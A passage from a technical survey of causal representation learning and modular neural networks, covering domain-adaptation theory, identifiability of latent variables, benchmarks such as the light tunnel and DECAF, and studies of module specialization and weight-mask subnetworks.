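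Their measurements of real data have a similar problem. Their estimates of how much the relation between features and outcome differs across domains are near 2 for seven of eight datasets. Those estimates are too high, because a yes-or-no outcome carries at most 1 bit of information. Hidden confounding is a plausible explanation of the benchmark results, but nobody has measured how much it explains.

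Reddy and colleagues also compared Nastl and Hardt's three groups of features on some of the same datasets. The table gives average accuracy in new domains. Group DRO minimizes the error in the group of training data where it is highest, and REx penalizes differences in error between training domains.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
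| Plain neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

These scores are averages over five random settings without tuning, so the low scores of IRM and REx are weak evidence of what those methods can do. Comparing the columns is more informative. Models scored 2.7 to 7.1 points lower with only the causal features than with all features. With the arguably causal features, every method scored within two points of its result with all features, and three of the five scored slightly higher.

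The benchmark evidence is therefore strong against using short lists of features that are certain to be causes, but much weaker against using longer lists of plausible causes. A near tie is also unsurprising when the longer lists overlap so much with the full set of features. For sepsis, 39 of the 40 features were arguably causal.

*CAFE* (2026) describes a program that builds new features from existing ones, using an approximate causal graph as a guide rather than a strict filter. On US census data, its models kept 91.4–95.2% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A leading correlation-based method did worse than the unprocessed features in two of these three moves. The comparison is between ways of building features, so it doesn't contradict Nastl and Hardt, who tested the effect of removing features.

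### A few labeled examples from the new domain

Much of this disagreement is about guessing in advance which relations will hold in a new domain. A learner with a few labeled examples from that domain can check which ones do, and Kostin and colleagues worked out how many examples this takes for linear regression.

Their learner starts with a list of candidate sets of inputs and trains one predictor for each on plenty of data from the old domain. Let Δ be the gap in error, measured in the new domain, between a candidate and the best candidate on the list. The learner can match the best candidate if every gap satisfies, roughly,

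Δ > log(number of candidates) / (number of new labeled examples)

up to a constant that the theorem leaves open. The theorem also requires that the best candidate is already good, that the inputs in the two domains are not too different, and that there are at least somewhat more new examples than inputs.

In the skin cancer model, suppose the list has two candidates, the full predictor and the invariant one with X₁, X₂ and X₄, and the symptom shifts by t = 1.5. The full predictor's error is 1/3 + 2.25/9 ≈ 0.583 and the invariant predictor's is 0.5, so the gap is Δ ≈ 0.083. If the constant were 1, the learner would need more than ln 2/Δ ≈ 0.69/0.083 ≈ 8.3 new examples, so at least nine. With t = 3, the gap is 0.83 and one example satisfies the condition, so only the theorem's minimum still applies. With t = 1.3, the gap is 0.021 and the learner needs 33 examples, but choosing the wrong predictor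 would increase its error by only 0.021.

Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples can be much less efficient. The general guarantee for that approach requires a gap of about √(log(number of candidates) / examples), which comes to 100 examples in the first case instead of nine. Kostin and colleagues' procedure is more careful:

1. Split the new examples in half, and train a fresh predictor on the first half alone.
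2. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from those of the fresh predictor. If none is left, use the fresh predictor.
3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, and discard those that are too far from it.
4. Repeat the third step until no more candidates drop out.

The second step protects against *negative transfer*, in which old data make a model worse than training on the new examples alone.

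Kostin and colleagues also prove that with two candidates and fewer new examples than some constant divided by Δ, no algorithm can reliably get within Δ/8 of the better candidate's error, even with unlimited data from the old domain. They leave open whether the number of candidates has to matter as much as it does in their condition.

The theorem applies to any list of candidates, including one made without considering causes. Causal knowledge helps by making the list shorter. Someone who knows nothing about the graph has to consider all 16 subsets of the four inputs. Because log 16 is four times log 2, choosing between two candidates takes about a quarter as many examples as choosing among 16 with the same gaps.

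In simulations of the skin cancer model, shorter lists of candidate predictors helped most when the shift was medium-sized. With small shifts, every list led to the full predictor. With large shifts, even the list of all 16 subsets led to the right invariant predictor, because the bad candidates failed so clearly. With medium shifts, four new examples were too few to rule out the bad candidates, and longer lists generally led to larger errors. Using eight examples reduced this problem considerably.

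With real data, it may not be possible to shorten the list of candidate predictor sets. Kostin and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, in a system with many unobserved influences. No set of genes passed the test of invariant causal prediction across the training domains, so they used all 512 subsets of the nine genes, which requires no causal knowledge.

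## Whether causal variables can be learned from raw data and reused

Kostin and colleagues had to consider all 512 subsets of nine genes, but their data already had a column for each gene. Camera images contain only pixels, so a learner has to work out the variables from them before it can reuse any mechanism.

### Two descriptions of the same images

Suppose every image in a collection shows a lamp, and two hidden numbers determine what the image looks like: the lamp's position z₁ and its brightness z₂. They vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two other numbers:

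a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The variables a and b each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so they have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. A decoder, the part of a model that turns hidden variables into images, can recover z₁ as (a − b)/√2 and z₂ as (a + b)/√2 and produce the same image. A model built on a and b therefore fits the collection perfectly, as does a model built on any other rotation of z₁ and z₂.

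A learner can't identify the underlying variables just by seeing more images of the same kind. Assuming that the variables don't follow a bell curve doesn't help in general either, because a flexible decoder can convert each variable to a bell curve, rotate the pair and convert it back. If position influences brightness, the decoder can also include the causal equation itself, leaving the learner with two noise terms that have no causal relation between them.

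The choice of variables matters when something changes. If someone moves all the lamps and raises z₁ by 2, a learner with the right variables sees one change. A learner with the rotated variables has to update two modules, because a rises by 1.41 and b falls by 1.41. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis can therefore be true and still not help a learner with the wrong variables. The example also suggests a remedy, because a learner that knows that only one variable changed can reject a and b, which both changed.

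### What extra information can recover

Researchers call variables *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from harmless differences, usually in the order of the variables and the scale of each one. For example, a learner may list brightness before position or store the logarithm of brightness, but it may not mix brightness and position in a single variable.

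Magliacane sorts the methods into four strategies. A method can restrict the causal model or the way it produces images, use several views of the same state, use interventions, or use the order of events in time. Researchers often combine these strategies.

The simplest case uses pairs of images. Suppose one pair shows the same color and shape in two positions, and another shows the same color and position with two shapes. Only color stays the same in both pairs, so together they single it out. Magliacane describes a theorem that generalizes this example. A learner can recover all the variables, up to order and scale, if it is told how many stay fixed in each pair and if every variable can be singled out by comparing what stays fixed in different pairs.

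With interventions, the learner compares distributions instead of single values. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, prove that one intervention per variable can be enough, even if it doesn't cut the variable off from its causes. An intervention on the last variable in the causal order leaves the distribution of all the earlier ones unchanged, so the learner can find those as a block. A similar argument isolates the last variable, and the learner then repeats the procedure on the rest. The learner must know the causal order of the interventions. General methods that lack this knowledge typically need two interventions per variable, each cutting the variable off from its causes.

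CITRIS, a method for image sequences, requires labels that show which variables someone intervened on at each step. The number of different interventions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, since one intervention can affect several at once. However, it can separate only what the interventions change. If they move an object sideways but never up or down, CITRIS isolates only the sideways coordinate of its position.

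Passive observation over time can also be enough to learn causal variables, under stronger assumptions. A method called iVAE uses an extra observed quantity, such as time, that makes the hidden variables independent of one another once its value is known. It fails when the hidden variables are normally distributed with a changing mean but a fixed variance. DMSVAE can handle that case, but assumes the causal graph has few links.

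Data from several domains help in a similar way. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes a result for linear models whose causal strengths and noise vary with the context. The result recovers the variables up to order and scale, but it requires a reference condition in which the causal influences vanish. More generally, variation between domains helps only if the model limits what can vary.

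### Symmetry without causes

All of these methods rely on knowing that something stayed the same: a value in paired images, a distribution under interventions, or the rule that leads from one time step to the next. Yao and colleagues argue that the methods find the variables through these symmetries, which need not have a causal origin. They show that 31 existing identification results are special cases of their theorem, which refers only to known symmetries.

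They also tested the argument on a simulated chain where z₁ causes z₂ and z₂ causes z₃. They gave z₂ a new distribution but let z₃ keep responding to z₂'s old value. This intervention is impossible in the real world, where changing a cause changes its effect. Their method still recovered z₁ and z₃, whose distributions had stayed the same.

This weakens one argument for the causal view. When a method recovers the right variables from interventions, its success may depend on stable distributions, which can also exist for other reasons. Causal assumptions are still needed to learn the graph that links the variables or to predict the effects of unseen interventions. They might not be needed to find a stable input for a familiar task, much as an invariant predictor can include a symptom.

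### DECAF

Recovering the variables in one domain is useful for transfer only if they still work in the next. *Towards the Reusability and Compositionality of Causal Representations* (Talon, Lippe and colleagues, 2024) introduces DECAF, a system for reusing the variables that do. In one example, from the video game *Pong*, interventions in the old domain change the ball's horizontal or vertical position, while those in the new domain change its distance from the center or its angle. If the ball is at (3, 4), doubling its distance from 5 to 10 moves it to (6, 8), so one intervention now changes both of the old variables. The variables for the paddles and scores still work, so they can be reused.

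DECAF deals with the change as follows:

1. In the old domain, an existing method learns the variables from 250,000 samples, with labels for the interventions.
2. A classifier learns to infer from the variables at successive time steps which of them someone intervened on.
3. The classifier runs in the new domain. If its rate of false alarms about a variable differs from the old rate by more than a set threshold, DECAF treats that variable as changed.
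4. An invertible network learns to convert the changed variables into new ones, each tied to a single intervention label. The old representation stays frozen.
5. The system reuses all the other variables as they are.

Talon and colleagues combined DECAF with four methods for learning the variables. The table gives their results for the ball's position in *Pong*, with 5,000 samples from the new domain. The first number in each cell is the R² between the true variables and the learned variables matched to them, which should be near 1. The second measures how strongly the true variables overlap with learned variables they aren't matched to, and should be near 0.

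| Method | No adaptation | Fine-tuning | DECAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITRIS | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.34 | 0.93 / 0.09 |
| LEAP | 0.85 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.16 | 0.84 / 0.18 |
| DMSVAE | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.53 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.14 |
| iVAE | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.71 / 0.20 |

DECAF helped CITRIS most. With LEAP, DECAF matched the true variables no better than the unadapted model, and the iVAE results varied widely between runs.

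The second benchmark showed tiles whose colors mixed six hidden variables, three of which changed. With 750 new samples, DECAF found every changed variable and wrongly flagged an unchanged one only once in forty transfers. Fine-tuning did worse than using the model without adaptation, though it improved with more data. The third benchmark used rendered 3D objects with a rotated coordinate system. With CITRIS, 1,000 samples were enough for fine-tuning to work well, while DECAF improved on the baselines for the other methods.

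The new domains therefore supplied between 0.3% and 2% as much data as the old one. These percentages overstate how much data the method saves, since fine-tuning starts from the same trained model and caught up on *Pong* when it had more samples. The method has an advantage only when there is little new data, as with the adapter library and the causal models in earlier sections.

DECAF can also combine variables from two old domains. On the colored tiles, it took three variables from one domain and the rest from another, and recovered them almost perfectly with 750 samples, which it used only to detect changes. In *Pong*, combining variables did not beat the baselines when DECAF was used with LEAP, which had not learned the ball's position properly in one of the old domains.

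These tests assume that someone labels every intervention. Talon and colleagues give gene knockouts as a realistic case, since researchers know which gene they have disabled. For three of the four methods, they also used the true values to match learned variables to real ones. The underlying process was the same in both domains, with only some variables redefined. The experiments show that learned variables can carry over despite such a change, but don't test whether they help a learner with later tasks.

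### Modular models of a block world

An earlier study, *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021), did measure performance on later tasks. The researchers trained models to predict what happens in two small worlds of colored blocks, using only 50 × 50 pixel images. In the physics world, a heavy block can push a lighter one but not the reverse. In the chemistry world, changing one block's color can change the colors of others, following a causal graph that the researchers choose.

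The comparison covered three designs. Monolithic networks compress the whole image into one representation. Graph networks represent each object separately and process every pair of objects. The modular networks, relatives of the RIMs described earlier, also represent objects separately but can learn one-way influences between them.

In one test of transfer, darker blocks were heavier, and models had to predict, without further training, how blocks in new shades would behave. Graph and modular networks did much better than monolithic ones. Modular networks also performed best as the number of objects grew, but their score for picking out the true state ten steps ahead still fell from over 90 with three objects to 50 with five.

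Modularity mattered less when the causal graph was simple. In chemistry worlds where each intervention could affect at most one other block, a monolithic autoencoder was among the best models, alongside the modular networks. Long chains of causes and effects were harder for every model.

Ke and colleagues then used the models to choose actions that would bring the blocks into a target arrangement. Graph and modular networks generally did better than monolithic ones, and in the chemistry world the modular networks did best in almost every case. But in the physics world, most models did only slightly better than random actions, including models with good prediction scores, so those scores were a poor guide to how well a model could choose actions.

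The study supports modular architecture in small worlds made of separate objects. It provides less evidence about causal variables, because the researchers judged the models by their predictions and actions but did not check whether the learned variables matched the true ones. Each model also trained on only 100,000 frames, so the monolithic models' weak results in 2021 are poor evidence about large networks trained on varied video.

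### A test with real light

Computer-generated images are convenient because researchers know the true variables, but the images tend to satisfy the assumptions of the method under test. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, looked for a real system simple enough that any general method ought to handle it. They chose a light tunnel, which is a box with a colored lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarizing filters between them. Its five control inputs are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the filters.

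The light passing through the filters is known to be proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), plus a small constant because the filters never block everything. About three quarters of the maximum gets through at angles of 10 and 40 degrees, and also at 50 and 80 degrees, so the dimming reveals only the difference between the angles. Reflections off the filter frames, however, reveal each angle separately. An ordinary network trained with the correct answers could recover all five inputs from the images, which shows that the images contain the necessary information.

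Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families, and repeated the tests with a simulator that produced similar images without noise.

The first method, contrastive learning, uses data from several domains with an intervention on each variable. Its score was the average correlation between each true variable and the learned one matched to it, where 1 is perfect. With 60,000 images, it scored 0.891 on simulated data and 0.285 on real data. The causal graphs it inferred from real images had five variables, and so only ten pairs, but needed an average of 7.6 corrections. Noise is probably the cause, because the theory can handle noise that is simply added to the image, but in the tunnel the filter angles also affect the strength of the noise.

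The second method compares several views of the same state. It recovered the three colors by matching camera images with light-sensor readings, even though those readings violated one of its assumptions. It failed to separate the two filter angles, even with sensors that measured each angle almost directly. The part of the network that processed the images had not captured the angles.

CITRIS failed on both real and simulated data. The average R² between the true variables and their learned counterparts was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data. Gamella and colleagues left out a model-selection step used in the original CITRIS work, because it requires knowing the true variables.

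Only the first failure clearly comes from the difference between real and simulated images. The other two may be due to training problems or unsuitable network designs, which the researchers could not rule out despite a large search over settings and help from the inventors of the first two methods. The cause matters little to a practitioner. The test was also generous in one respect, because the researchers generated the causal relations among the inputs to follow each method's assumptions, and only the step from inputs to measurements was real.

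The main response so far has been a correction by Gamella and colleagues, who originally reported that all the methods "fail to recover" the causal factors. After discussions with Francesco Locatello and his colleagues, Gamella's team clarified how the tunnel turns inputs into images and fixed an incorrect statement about one of the scores. They also revised the abstract to say that the methods fail to consistently recover the factors, which better reflects the result on colors.

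### Later methods and later tasks

No later method seems to have passed the light-tunnel test. Newer papers report good recovery, but on generated data:

- *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) recovers the exact causal graph of four yes-or-no variables from 10,000 artificial images of balls.
- *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) reports average correlations of about 0.95 on synthetic data, and uses real data only to test forecasts.
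- *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) is about real cells, but checks the recovery of variables on rendered 3D objects.

The true values of hidden variables are hard to obtain for real data, as *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains. That paper uses *CausalVerse* (2025), a set of detailed simulations with between 3 and 129 hidden variables, which are harder than simulations of bouncing balls.

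High scores can also be misleading. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that R² measures how well a representation predicts a variable, not whether the representation has isolated that variable. If position and brightness have a correlation of 0.9, a representation that contains only position will predict brightness with an R² of 0.81. A representation could therefore score high on every variable even though one is missing.

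Evidence that recovering the causal variables improves transfer to a later task is limited. It comes partly from older work on *disentangled* representations, in which each learned variable captures one factor, such as color or size. Talon and colleagues cite studies in which such representations made learning more efficient. They also cite studies in which the usual assumption that factors vary independently hurt generalization, because real factors are often correlated.

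The right variables would plausibly help. If a task depends only on the lamp's position, a learner with those variables can ignore brightness, so changes in brightness won't affect it. A learner with the rotated variables needs both of them, weighted so that brightness cancels exactly. It can learn those weights from plenty of varied data, so any benefit should again be largest when examples are few.

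The most encouraging result on real data comes from Yao, Rancati and their co-authors, who improved estimates of a treatment's effect in ecology experiments. Existing methods had not fitted the data, even though the experiments included several views and some interventions. But *CausalVerse* lists the dataset as having no ground truth, so nobody can check whether the improved representation contains the right variables. The method also enforced a known symmetry, which need not be causal.

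An engineer may be able to skip the recovery step. Kostin and colleagues studied adaptation with images from the same kind of light tunnel by training linear predictors on fixed features from CLIP, a general-purpose image model.

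## Whether trained modules match the true mechanisms

Even a learner that starts with the right variables has to divide its knowledge among its modules. On the causal view, this division should follow the mechanisms in the world. Researchers can check whether it does only when they know the true mechanisms, so almost all the evidence comes from artificial data.

### Four networks and a known set of rules

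Mittal and colleagues generated examples from a fixed number of rules, R. In their simplest set-up, each example contains two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a context c that selects one of the rules with equal probability. The correct output is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where every rule has its own pair of coefficients. For example, if rule 1 has the coefficients 2 and −1 and rule 2 has 0.5 and 3, the inputs 1 and 2 give 0 under rule 1 and 6.5 under rule 2. Some versions asked only for the sign of y, and others used sequences, with rules that suited recurrent networks or attention.

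The researchers drew the coefficients at random, so a learner can't infer anything about one rule from another. Real mechanisms are unlikely to be this cleanly separated. If training can't produce the right division between modules here, there is little reason to expect it to do so on messier data.

Four kinds of network, all of roughly the same size, received the same inputs:

- The **monolithic** network has no modules.
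- In the **modular** network, whose output is a weighted sum of the modules' answers, the weights depend on both the numbers and the context.
- In the **context-routed** network, the weights depend only on the context, so the numbers can't distract the router.
- The **correctly assigned** network gives all the weight to one module for each rule, as the researchers specify.

With enough capacity, the monolithic network can compute anything the others can, and each later network on the list can compute only a subset of what the one before it can. The correct assignment can therefore only help by making a good solution easier to find, because it doesn't make any new solution possible.

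Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on 2 to 32 rules, with new examples at every step. The modular networks had exactly one module per rule. On the simplest tasks, each network was trained on 25.6 million examples, so a shortage of data can't explain the results.

### Scoring the division of work

Averaging the routing weights for each rule shows how a trained network divides its work. The table shows an invented network with four rules and four modules.

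| | Module A | Module B | Module C | Module D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average use | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

Module C does nothing and module D handles two rules, which is a case of *collapse*. One of the two collapse scores that Mittal and colleagues define depends on the least-used module:

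collapse = 1 − R × (average use of the least-used module)

Here the score is 1 − 4 × 0 = 1, the worst possible value. The other score reflects the underuse of every module, so it is lower when only one is idle.

*Specialization* is the degree to which each module handles one rule and no other. One score for it uses mutual information, which measures how much the active module reveals about the rule:

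specialization score = 1 − I(module; rule) / log R

A score of 0 is perfect. In the table, knowing that A or B is active identifies the rule, while knowing that D is active only narrows it to two. On average, knowing the active module supplies 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four rules, so the score is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. A second score measures the distance to the nearest table with exactly one 1 in every row and column, and a third measures whether a module's use rises and falls with the frequency of its rule.

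Collapse and specialization need separate scores because a network can do well on one and badly on the other. If every module had a weight of 0.25 on every rule, the collapse score would be 0, the best possible, and the specialization score would be 1, the worst possible. Penalties that even out the use of experts in language models therefore can't guarantee that each expert specializes.

### What the correct assignment adds

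The correctly assigned network performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. Its advantage was largest when there were many rules. With only a few rules, monolithic networks did about as well as modular ones, and sometimes better.

Modular networks that had to learn their own routing usually beat monolithic ones by only a small margin. They left some modules unused and assigned several rules to others. Both problems got worse as the number of rules grew, which is when dividing the rules well would have helped most. Random routing left no modules unused, but it produced no specialization.

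Hiding the numbers from the router helped somewhat. The context-routed networks made fewer errors and collapsed less than the ordinary modular ones, but they specialized only marginally better. This failure is striking because the router only had to learn which module to use for each context. A likely cause is the early-lead problem that Parascandolo and colleagues had with their competing experts.

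These experiments are better evidence about learning many rules at once than about transfer. The tests under changed conditions used only larger numbers or different sequence lengths, and performance on them mostly tracked performance on the ordinary tests. No test used a combination of rules that had been held back from training. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the networks and used only soft routing, so better training might narrow the gap.

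Earlier work on language found a similar gap between given and learned structure. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, compared general-purpose networks with modular ones that need background knowledge to set up. The modular networks generalized much more systematically, but their success depended heavily on their layout (how the modules were connected). When a network had to learn the layout or the form of its modules from data, it often learned one that did not generalize. Bahdanau and colleagues suggested that modularity may need to be combined with explicit penalties or prior assumptions.

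### How shortcuts prevent specialization

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, worked out one reason why training fails to separate the parts of a task. They studied linear networks, which are simple enough that they could calculate the whole course of training.

In their example, an agent has to reach one of eight objects that differ in size, shape and color. The input gives these three features and a label unique to the object. The agent must produce a series of left and right turns that depends only on the features, and a memorized routine that differs for each object.

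Three objects are enough to learn the turns from the features alone, if none of the three is redundant. Three objects chosen at random are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91%. Learning the full task, including the labels and routines, requires all eight.

During training, however, the label predicts the turns as well as the features do, and gradient descent uses both. Suppose a network trains on four objects with uncorrelated features, with each feature coded as +1 or −1 and each label as 1. The relevant feature will supply 4/5 of the signal for a turn, and the label will supply 1/5. A new object has an unfamiliar label, so the output is 0.8 instead of 1.

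Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided linear network always has this flaw on this family of tasks. The flaw matters more when the shortcut is stronger. An output of 0.8 still clearly indicates the right turn, but coding the labels as 4 instead of 1 would reduce the output to 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2.

Separate modules for the turns and the routines were not enough, because the module for turns still received the labels. The network learned the turns from the features alone only when the researchers also kept the labels out of that module. Even a slightly wrong division brought the problem back. The researchers give the example of a module meant to recognize red things. If many of the red things in its training images are Ferraris, it may learn to look for the Ferrari logo and then fail to find a red ball.

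They found a similar effect in a nonlinear network. Its input was an image of three handwritten digits side by side, and it was trained to classify each digit and also to classify the whole number, from 0 to 999, as one of 1,000 categories. A single network learned the digits more slowly because the whole-number task interfered, and it did worse on new images. A network with separate halves for the two tasks classified the digits with almost no error on both training and test images. But the researchers made this division themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce it.

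Jarvis and colleagues conclude that systematic generalization requires a modular architecture, but their proof covers only linear networks on tasks with a built-in shortcut. Redhardt and colleagues later got standard nonlinear networks to recombine components by training them on enough varied tasks.

### When a network can recover the components

In the set-up studied by Schug and colleagues, the components of the tasks are tables of weights. Suppose a learner has as many modules as there are components and fits the training tasks perfectly. The conditions that Schug and colleagues proved for recombination, including connected support, then also guarantee that its modules are linear combinations of the true tables, though not necessarily the tables themselves.

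For example, suppose the true tables are Θ₁ and Θ₂, and the network's two modules have learned A = Θ₁ + Θ₂ and B = Θ₁ − Θ₂. Neither module matches a true table, but the network can still produce any mixture of the tables perfectly, because Θ₁ = (A + B)/2 and Θ₂ = (A − B)/2. However, if Θ₁ changes, both modules have to change, much as moving the lamps in the previous section changed both of the rotated variables. The network therefore needs matching modules to get the small updates expected under the causal view, even though it can recombine the tables without them.

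The theorem also requires that the learner not be too large. A learner with more modules than training tasks could use a separate module for each task and never learn what the tasks share. In experiments, a little extra capacity made training easier, but recovery became noticeably worse when the learner had more than eight times as many hidden units as necessary, or more than twice as many modules. Recovery worsened only when each task used a component fully or not at all, and not when the strength of the components varied from task to task.

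The theory does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the right solution. In practice, the modular networks' accuracy fell when a task combined more components than any training task had. When a component never appeared in training, the modular networks did worse than the two monolithic methods in the comparison on tasks that needed it.

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, proved a condition that applies to any model built from separate computing steps. Under the condition, a model that gets every training example right will also be right on new combinations. The condition has three parts:

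1. The model's steps line up with the steps of the task.
2. On the training data, each intermediate value in the model corresponds to only one value in the task.
3. The model makes no unnecessary distinctions, so each intermediate value in the task corresponds to only one value in the model.

Li illustrates the condition with a task that has three inputs, each 0 or 1:

y = (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃

The operation ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Training covers six of the eight possible inputs and leaves out 100 and 110. The network first computes h from x₁ and x₂, then y from h and x₃.

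If h is different for each of the four pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the network can still fit all six training examples. But the training examples never combine the values for 10 and 11 with x₃ = 0, so the network's outputs for 100 and 110 are arbitrary. If h can take only two values, the network must use one for 01 and 10 and the other for 00 and 11 to fit the training data. The final step then receives the same input for 100 as for 010, which the network has learned.

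In this example, the right architecture is not enough without a way to remove redundant distinctions. Li suggests designing the architecture from prior knowledge of the task, choosing training data varied enough to rule out ambiguity, and using a penalty to remove redundancy.

Li also proved that the condition is necessary, and checked both directions with the proof assistant Lean. The necessity proof assumes that the model fits its training data and that every input a step receives in the test already occurred in training. Any sequence of steps can count as the "steps of the task" if it gives the right answers and meets the second assumption. The proof uses the model's own steps as the steps of the task, so the two match automatically. The theorem therefore does not show that a model must copy the process that generated the data. A monolithic network could meet the condition with internal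 steps that look nothing like the true mechanisms.

### How many examples matching modules save

A network whose modules match the task may need far fewer examples. To learn an arbitrary smooth function of several inputs, a learner needs examples from every region of the input space. With ten values per input, that means 10⁵ (100,000) examples for five inputs and 10¹⁰ (ten billion) for ten. But if the output is a sum of functions of one input each, and each module handles one function, each module only has to cover the values of one input.

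*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* develops this idea mathematically for tasks of the form

y(x) = y₁(U₁x) + y₂(U₂x) + … + y_k(U_kx)

Each function depends only on the few combinations of the inputs that its U selects. According to the theory, the number of examples a monolithic network needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, while a modular network with the same form as the task needs a number that doesn't depend on the dimensions. The theory treats a network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which isn't true of real networks, but its predictions fitted the main trends when the researchers trained ordinary networks to predict sums of sine waves.

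The main difficulty in practice is finding the right U for each module. On the sine-wave task, modular networks that started from random weights needed more examples than monolithic ones. The researchers therefore added a step before ordinary training. Fitting the data along the wrong directions generally takes large weights, so they searched for directions along which small weights were enough to fit them. The modules then started close to the true directions, and the network did nearly as well as one given the true directions.

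On a harder version with five inputs and five modules, the test error was 1.30 for the monolithic network, 0.56 for an ordinary modular network and 0.39 for a modular network with the extra step. Here even the ordinary modular network clearly beat the monolithic one. The gap between the two modular networks is less certain because it is about the size of its standard error over five runs.

The method also worked when the network had to classify several small photographs at once, joined into a single input. The extra step made each module sensitive to a single photograph before any training on the task. The trained network could classify combinations of categories that had not appeared together in training.

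In these experiments, the number of examples needed still rose with the number of dimensions, contrary to the theory. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training modular networks. They also specified in advance that the output was a sum and, in the experiments, how many modules to use. A learner without this information would face a harder problem.

### Modules that emerge from noise

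Networks may also develop modules without having them built in. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* describes fully connected networks that separated into modules during training. They had four inputs and four outputs, with each output a function of a different input. An ordinary network learned the task by mixing the inputs in its early layers and separating them again later.

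Adding noise of a fixed size to the units didn't change this. But when the noise grew with a unit's activity, as it roughly does in brain cells, the connections separated into four groups, one for each function.

A small linear network shows why the kind of noise matters. Suppose it copies two inputs to two outputs, and only one input is active at a time, with a value of 1. The first design below gives each input its own hidden unit, while the second spreads each input equally over two units and recombines them at the output. If the noise variance in each unit is proportional to its activity, the unit adds an expected error proportional to that activity times the sum of its squared outgoing weights.

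| Design | Unit activities | Error, fixed noise | Error, activity-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 1 and 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mixed units | 0.71 and 0.71 | 2 | 1.41 |

With fixed noise, mixing does not increase the error, because both units are equally noisy whatever their activity. With activity-dependent noise, the separate design has the smaller error. A linear network shows this advantage only because the inputs are sparse. In the main experiments, where all the inputs were active together, the network also needed a suitable nonlinearity.

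Noise slows learning and makes the trained network less accurate, so the researchers replaced it with a penalty on the same product of activity and squared outgoing weights. The penalty produced the same division into four groups. Other tasks required the network to mix two of the channels, either before or after computing the functions. The network did all the mixing in one layer, the first or the last as the task required, and kept the channels separate everywhere else.

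Finding the division in this way takes a lot of data. To learn that an output depends on only one input, the network has to see that changing each of the others makes no difference, and this takes examples close together in every direction. The researchers estimate the number of examples for D independent functions as

N ≈ β × D × nᴰ

where n is the number of points needed to cover one dimension and β is a factor greater than 1. With n = 10 and four functions, this gives at least 40,000 examples, while a learner that already knew the division might need only about ten. The penalty therefore leads the network to the right modules but does not avoid the exponential growth in examples that matching modules are supposed to prevent.

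The benefits come after the network has become modular. With enough training data, networks trained with the new penalty tolerated noise better than networks trained with a standard penalty on the weights. The researchers then gave networks separate channels from the start and trained them on functions such as

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]

where χ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are each functions of a single variable. The modular networks extrapolated well beyond their training data, while fully connected networks without the built-in division did not. Since the researchers supplied the channels, this result supports the value of a correct division but does not show that a network can carry over a division it has found for itself. They compare the built-in channels to the organization of the brain, which often develops early in life under the guidance of processes that evolved over a much longer time.

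## Whether ordinary networks contain reusable parts

Most networks in practical use are trained without any penalty that favors separate channels. They might still develop parts that each do one job and serve several tasks. A monolithic network would then already have much of what supporters of modules want to build in. Because such a network has no modules to score for specialization, researchers first have to find candidate parts. They then have to show that a part does only one job and that the network reuses it wherever that job comes up.

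### Cutting out a subnetwork with a mask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested for both properties with a *weight mask*, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some of a network's weights and deletes the others. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
2. Pick one part of the task, such as addition.
3. Give every weight a probability of staying, which starts at 0.9. Adjust these probabilities so that the network still adds correctly, with a penalty for keeping weights.
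4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above one half. They form the *subnetwork* for addition.

The mask can only keep or delete a weight, because rescaling weights might change what the network computes. Reversing the mask deletes the subnetwork and shows what the rest of the network can do.

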